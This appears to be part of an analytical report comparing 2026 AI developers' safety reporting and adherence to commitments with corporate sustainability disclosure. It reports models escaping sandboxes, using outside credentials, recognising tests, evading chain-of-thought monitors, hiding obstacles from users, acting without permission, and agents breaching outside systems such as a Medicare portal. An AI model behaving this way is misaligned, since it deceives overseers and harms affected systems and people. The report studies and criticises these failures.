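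In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described the model's dangers mostly through examples and warned that the safeguards were brittle in some cases. For GPT-4o, it added a scorecard that rated the model's overall risk as "medium" because that was its highest rating in any category, given for persuasion. In the o1 card, OpenAI cautioned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since different prompting or fine-tuning might reveal greater capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 was 124 pages long.

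Some reports are no longer tied to a product launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and has sections on redactions and on changes to the company's safety framework. More than 65 of its pages concern one danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings. OpenAI has instead issued more cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for an image generator and a cybersecurity model, and several addenda to cards for the GPT-6 family. Frequent updates keep the information current, but a reader may have to consult several documents to learn about one model.

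### Five developers compared

The documents below are the most recent for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Google and Meta entries rely on Samadi's account of earlier models, and Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model.

| Developer and model | Main dangers tested | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biological weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks, misalignment | Risk from misalignment is "low"; the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons |
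| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misalignment | "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, "High" in the other two tracked categories |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation | The model reached none of Google's critical capability levels |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons | Probably high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, acceptable after them |

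The developers largely agree on which dangers to test for, but they rate different things. OpenAI rates what a model can do. Anthropic uses "low" to describe how likely a catastrophe is, and Meta uses "acceptable" to describe the risk that remains after its safeguards. A "Critical" rating from OpenAI and a "low" one from Anthropic could therefore describe equally dangerous models. Climate reports had a similar problem when companies measured the same emissions in different ways.

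The companies' methods vary too. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model could solve most of them only by escaping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model deceives the user about a broken search tool, and a simulation based on the company's internal coding traffic. Google split its evidence for Gemini 3 Pro among a short model card, a longer report on the most serious risks and a supplement on methods, which states that some scores for rival models came from the rivals rather than from Google's own tests.

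Anthropic and OpenAI both name outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute tested models for both companies, METR tested for Anthropic, and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Samadi also finds that Meta made external evaluations explicit in its Muse Spark report. That report contains confidence intervals and a log of changes, whereas Meta released its previous flagship, Llama 4, without a technical report.

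xAI disclosed the least. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that the company shared no information about its model's risks or the steps it took to reduce them. That finding dates from December 2025 and concerns one flagship model, so it doesn't establish what xAI has published about the models it released in 2026.

### Precise tests and vague thresholds

Hajin Kim and her co-authors judged sustainability reports by how specific, quantitative and promotional they were, and by how much bad news they contained. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards do well on quantitative detail. For example, they report that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

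The reports are much less specific about how a result affects the decision to release a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for biology tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what higher number would have crossed it.

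If a developer doesn't decide before the test whether a result such as 30 working days, or a 5 for feasibility, would be enough, it can always find a reason to call the latest model only slightly more worrying than the last. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic's judgements are mostly good. There is also a reasonable case for relying on judgement, because no single test measures whether somebody could make a weapon, and a rigid cut-off could be too high or too low.

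Anthropic's Risk Report sets out its reasoning on misalignment as eight claims. One is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Listing the claims separately makes the argument easier to attack, because critics can identify the one they doubt. However, they may not know how much the overall rating would change if they were right.

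The thresholds come from developers' safety frameworks, which are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

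These scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices, while AI developers are trying to plan for dangers that haven't appeared yet. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where that company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies could borrow many governance practices from other industries without waiting for AI research to advance. One example is involving internal auditors, on which seven of the 12 companies scored zero.

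Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Some companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, so if all of them became less careful, each could still claim to be no worse than the rest.

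Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. They argue for change logs, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Their scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, and scoring is partly subjective. The scores cover the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since revised its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Its August Risk Report has a section on each change.

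### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on.) The researchers define 100 indicators, each a piece of information a company could publish. They collect and score what each company has disclosed about its flagship model, and let the company respond before they publish the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies.

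| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | 95 |

Changes in the Index explain part of the rise in average scores in 2024 and part of the fall in 2025, so neither change is due only to AI companies disclosing more or less.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index used only information that was already public. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports for the Index, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they made several stricter to ensure that disclosures were useful, and added new topics. A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

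The sample also changed in 2025, when four low-scoring companies joined the Index: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

Some of the decline reflected reduced disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by between 2 and 6. All five companies faced the tighter indicators, so the tightening alone probably doesn't explain the larger drops, although a stricter indicator may hurt one company more than another. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores despite the changes.

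The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the researchers also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Some companies that wrote their own reports in 2024, including Anthropic and Mistral, left the researchers to prepare the initial reports in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort a company made to answer the questions.

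Disclosure was weakest on training data, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Companies disclosed many tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may do well on questions it was trained on.

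Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. AI developers could have copied the requirements for this part of their reporting directly from sustainability frameworks, which have included energy use and emissions disclosures for decades.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the Index. They are the five large developers in it that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously low ranking but gain little from a high one. This fits the history of sustainability reporting, where companies suffered for publishing no report but rarely for publishing a vague one. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the researchers inferred the companies' motives from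 their scores. Large developers may also have more trade secrets to protect than IBM does, or face more lawsuits over their training data.

The Index is a poor guide to safety reporting in particular. A company earns credit for explaining its data-retention policy as well as for its risk evaluations, and a developer with a candid system card can still score low if it withholds its training data. Like Marquis and Toffel's absolute disclosure ratio, the score counts the topics a company covers without weighting them by the harm they involve.

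### Models used inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before selling it, and may never sell it. Such a model can still do harm, for example by inserting a flaw into the code that trains its successor. This internal use can easily go unreported because system cards accompany product launches.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes what developers should publish about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. The proposal also covers models that customers can buy, since one model may do both jobs. It groups the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and gives priority to four items:

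- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Developers already disclose some information about how they use their models internally. Anthropic said that it used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development, and that it ran a 24-hour test for misalignment before giving more of its staff access. It also said that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

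The amount of detail varies a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers internal deployment on a single page but has about 12 pages on whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it. Anthropic's Risk Report has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use, followed by a discussion of the limitations.

According to the proposal, developers have only weak incentives to mislead in such reports, because a written record could be used against them later. But companies that told CDP about their emissions targets had also created a written record, and most of those that missed a target left the failure out of their sustainability reports. The proposal does acknowledge that outsiders can't confirm a report's claims about internal models without access to those models.

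In November 2026 some of the most important news about unreleased models came from employees. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that the companies' next models were more capable than anything released but harder to control in internal tests, and that the public might never get some of them. OpenAI had published a document six days earlier that mentioned pauses in its internal training, but readers of the system cards for released models would have had little idea of how the next ones were behaving.

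### When a better score doesn't mean a safer model

A developer can publish an accurate safety score and still mislead readers about what the developer has achieved. Ren and colleagues tested for this in their 2024 study of safetywashing. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on standard tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. They then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability scores.

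In this invented example, five models take two safety tests, on which a higher score is meant to be safer:

| Model | General capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 | 60 |
| 2 | 35 | 48 | 45 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 4 | 65 | 63 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 55 |

Test A ranks the models in the same order as their general capability, so the rank correlation is 1. Test B ranks them almost independently of capability, with a correlation of −0.1. The developer of model 5 could present the model's score of 70 on test A as progress in safety, even though building a more capable model would by itself have produced much the same score.

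Many of the safety benchmarks in the study, including those for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, behaved like test A. On others, such as tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse. When a benchmark correlates highly with capability, the developer deserves little credit for special work on safety, and the benchmark can't show whether safety is keeping up with capability. It still has some value, since a more truthful model may well be safer whatever the cause.

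The 2026 cards contain many results that don't simply rise with capability. For example, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 worse than Opus 5 on some tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether models bypass restrictions, mislead users about obstacles or carry out unauthorised requests from other AI agents, and a model could get worse at any of these while improving at mathematics.

A newer difficulty is that capable models can recognise a test. Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1 in the figures above, but according to Help Net Security, it and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Mythos 5.2 may have learned to respect its limits, or only to behave well when it suspects a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

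Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. OpenAI found, somewhat to its surprise, that models which often reasoned about the test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing them. But OpenAI warned that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. A developer could therefore mislead its readers, and perhaps itself, by reusing an old test to show progress.

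### How much bad news do developers publish?

The strongest evidence against calling AI safety reports greenwash is the bad news that developers volunteer. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review of it, quotes several unflattering findings from the opening summary:

- Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
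- Both had become easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into ignoring their safety rules, and OpenAI had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.
- In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on the problem with obstacles, called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI disclosed the problem despite a commercial reason to keep quiet, since it would worry a customer who wants an AI agent to run projects unsupervised. Anthropic was similarly open about Opus 5.5's weakness at refusing malicious requests.

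Sustainability reports contain few comparable admissions, as the missed emissions targets showed. The two AI developers put theirs in their opening summaries, where even a hurried reader would see them.

Companies have less reason to hide apparently bad news when it also helps them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This is a serious warning, but security firms and governments also learn from it that OpenAI has a very powerful product. When Anthropic reports that a model is poor at judging whether a biological idea is new, it admits a weakness in the product but supports its conclusion that the model isn't dangerous enough to cross a threshold. The findings about jailbreaks and hidden obstacles are better evidence of candour, because they make the model look both less safe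 and less useful.

Most of the promotional writing appears outside the safety reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with the models' achievements, including two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It covers safety and alignment after performance and science. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, by contrast, turns to the safety tests after a few sentences of praise. Delmas and Burbano's account would predict this difference between what the people who test a model write and what the people who sell it write. Someone who reads only the announcement gets a more favourable picture, though the announcement isn't false.

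Anthropic and OpenAI therefore publish more bad news than most companies do in their sustainability reports. It is harder to tell whether they publish all of it. The selective discloser that Lyon and Maxwell describe reports its successes and hides its failures, but a more careful company could admit several moderate failures and hide a severe one. Kim and Lyon caught the electric utilities by checking their reports against compulsory fuel records, but nobody outside an AI company has an equivalent record of every test the company ran.

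The closest thing to such a check in 2026 concerned how much AI speeds up a developer's own research. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz argued that after METR's estimate, Anthropic couldn't confidently conclude that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its threshold for automated research.

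METR's central estimate is just below a doubling. It is for a later internal model than the one Anthropic released, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in capability. The dispute is about how Anthropic interpreted uncertain evidence, not about a result it concealed. The dispute would have been much harder to raise if Anthropic had been the only source of the estimate.

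## Do AI developers act as their published commitments say?

A developer can admit a model's faults in its system card and still break a promise about how it will handle them. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to publish safety frameworks by a deadline and to apply certain safeguards to dangerous models. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't make a model safe. Companies accused of breaking one of these promises have usually replied that the promise didn't apply.

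### Publishing on time

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only evidence that each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

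The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

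A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some scores are generous, though. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 percent of their decisions, partly because the White House had worded the commitments vaguely.

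The promise companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. According to Freshfields, a law firm, each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

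Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and four more joined later. By June 2026, 12 of them had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the other eight as of December 2025. Six had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

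Some of the 12 were late or incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had not fully kept their promise. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the group's monitoring, describes xAI's first draft as mostly placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

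Developers have also released models before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing one at all. In spring 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

It is harder to judge whether Google kept its commitment in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Deep Think's score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said that it had also done further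 tests and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

In all three cases the company relied on a definition: the release was experimental, the model wasn't at the frontier, or the update wasn't a new model. Some such exemptions are sensible, since a minor update doesn't need a hundred-page report. But the developer decides which category a model belongs in, much as the electric utilities in the Energy Department's registry chose their own baselines.

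Developers can publish safety reports on time when they choose to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, the day the rollout began, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

### Keeping to the framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against misalignment, including the model deceiving people or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53 had just made it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework, so the Midas Project was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

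OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and the opinions of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

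Zvi Mowshowitz, Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, all outside readers of the framework, did not find it ambiguous. The system card was inconsistent. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, and the model may have lacked the autonomy in question. But OpenAI could have corrected the wording beforehand, and instead it published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model. If a developer can decide what a rule means on the day the rule applies, the rule does little to restrain the developer.

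The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The claim was still only an allegation in September, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations. These concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. In the framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model to one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

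Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

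This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because readers can see whether a system card states a tier. Although the Astra card omits the tiers, it covers alignment at length, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. However, the Midas Project points out that the framework has no rating for loss of control, so readers never got OpenAI's overall judgment of that danger.

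xAI set itself an unusually clear rule in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI's explanation would be more convincing if the framework had included the exception from the start.

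### Changing the promise

Anthropic avoided a possible breach by changing its policy. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model crossed a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise about conduct and partly replaced it with promises to publish more information, including the Risk Reports described earlier.

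Gallagher relays two reasons given by Anthropic's staff. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped and they didn't, less careful companies might produce the same dangerous models. This argument has some force, but any company in a race could use it to justify dropping almost any burdensome promise.

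Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said that the threat of a pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to publish a less honest system card. A company can more easily admit that a model has crossed a threshold if it doesn't then have to pause.

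In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that developers would discard voluntary safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not accept a long delay. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had already protected itself from legal consequences. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. This framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in its voluntary policy, which it could still rewrite.

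Nearly a third of the companies with emissions targets for 2020 stopped mentioning them without reporting that they had met them. Anthropic was more open about changing its safety policy, since it published the new version and its staff defended the change in public. But the new policy requires less of the company when safeguards fall short, whereas some companies that dropped a climate target had replaced it with a more ambitious one.

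It is also harder to tell what Anthropic gained by changing its policy. Outsiders could see from companies' reported emissions which of the dropped climate targets the companies would have missed. They cannot make a similar estimate of whether Anthropic's old policy would soon have forced a pause, because that depends on how Anthropic would have judged its own models against its own thresholds.

### How promptly OpenAI reported incidents

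In 2026 several of OpenAI's models acted on outside computer systems without permission. The dates show how long the company took to notice and then to tell anyone.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July, over about two and a half days | Days later | Hugging Face told OpenAI | OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July |
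| DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers | Before September | Weeks before the story broke | Unclear | Reuters and outside researchers, in early September |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | The prime minister, on 23 September |

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly after learning of it, and published a technical report in August. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards.

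OpenAI took much longer to notice the attack than to announce it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after someone had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki incident voluntarily. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Reuters report in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* says OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

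OpenAI then conceded that it needed to disclose more, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It promised to publish its own framework within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted whether a voluntary framework would be enough. The lack of a standard may explain uncertainty about minor cases, but OpenAI had already decided that one incident was serious enough to announce, and it could have mentioned the other.

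In the Australian case, 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first 55 days, which was a failure of monitoring. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company then waited another 29 days to tell the agency, and only this second delay was a decision to hold back bad news.

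OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

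Albanese's government was also slow. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Both Albanese and OpenAI said they had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records.

All three incidents involved OpenAI, so they aren't evidence of how quickly Anthropic, Google or Meta report their own. Anthropic did acknowledge incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its risk rating in August.

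California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment.

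The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If so, the cases in the table are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, and may be among the worst. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

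No court has ruled on any of these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. But the Los Angeles Times reported the state's complaint that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish a long report on one incident and say little about the others.

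### Pausing and shelving models

OpenAI has also stopped work and said so. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. About a week later it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of why. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

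The decision hurt OpenAI, and its critics gave it credit. Mowshowitz praised the company for making the decision publicly. A company that cared only about its image could have delayed the model without explanation, since few outsiders would have known why.

The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI's published rules restrain the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the cancellation as a decision in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An AI agent that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel the model.

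OpenAI also gave no figure for how much deception is too much. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model tended to leave out known obstacles. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have found better safeguards, but a reader couldn't have predicted from the published rules alone that OpenAI would cancel one model and release the other.

### How much a few cases can prove

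These cases show that AI developers sometimes don't act as their published commitments say. xAI released a model that scored above its own limit, several companies missed the Seoul deadline, and OpenAI withheld news of incidents it knew about. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is less conclusive because it depends on the meaning of a sentence and on an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure.

The known failures don't show how often AI developers break their commitments. Jiang and colleagues could calculate how often companies missed their emissions targets because they started with a list of companies that had set them. Nobody has a comparable list of AI developers' promises, so the known failures are the ones somebody noticed. Many of the accusations also come from the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules. Its factual claims about missing tiers and test scores are easy to check, but it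 has little reason to search as hard for promises that companies kept.

The known cases probably also overrepresent developers that make precise promises. Critics could check xAI's limit of 50 percent and OpenAI's three tiers because both were specific. A simple count of violations would make a developer with a vaguer framework look more trustworthy than xAI or OpenAI.

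## How far has AI safety reporting moved from voluntary to required?

AI developers must now publish much of what they used to publish by choice. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law as well as a promise. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers still decide most of what they promise in a framework, partly because legislators had no settled standard to copy.

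### The voluntary standards

The closest counterpart to GRI is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. That October they agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing a system for dangers before release. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it in February 2025. Its questions include how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

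All participants answer the same questions and the public can read the answers, as with CDP's climate questionnaire. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and most of the questions are about processes, so a developer can describe how it tests for biological risks without giving any results. Companies that supported the TCFD also tended to favour the headings that revealed least.

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and other researchers proposed in August 2025, is much narrower. It covers only how a developer reports tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and her colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM gives developers a three-page template and is also meant to help outsiders judge whether a system card contains enough detail.

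A system card might report only that a model scored 62 percent on a virology test. Under STREAM, the developer would also explain which threat the test represents, how it scored the answers, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how human experts did on the same questions. It would also explain how the score affected its judgement of the danger and what result would have changed that judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic left out this last item for Mythos 5.2. STREAM makes vague test reports easy to recognise, though it can't show whether the developer ran the right tests.

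Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, builds directly on sustainability standards. It is for any company that develops or uses AI, and it concerns the company as a whole, whereas STREAM concerns tests of one model. The draft keeps the TCFD's four headings, under which it suggests questions such as these:

- Who on the board is responsible for AI, and what expertise do they have?
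- What percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses, such as policing or mental health advice?
- What thresholds trigger the board's attention or public disclosure?
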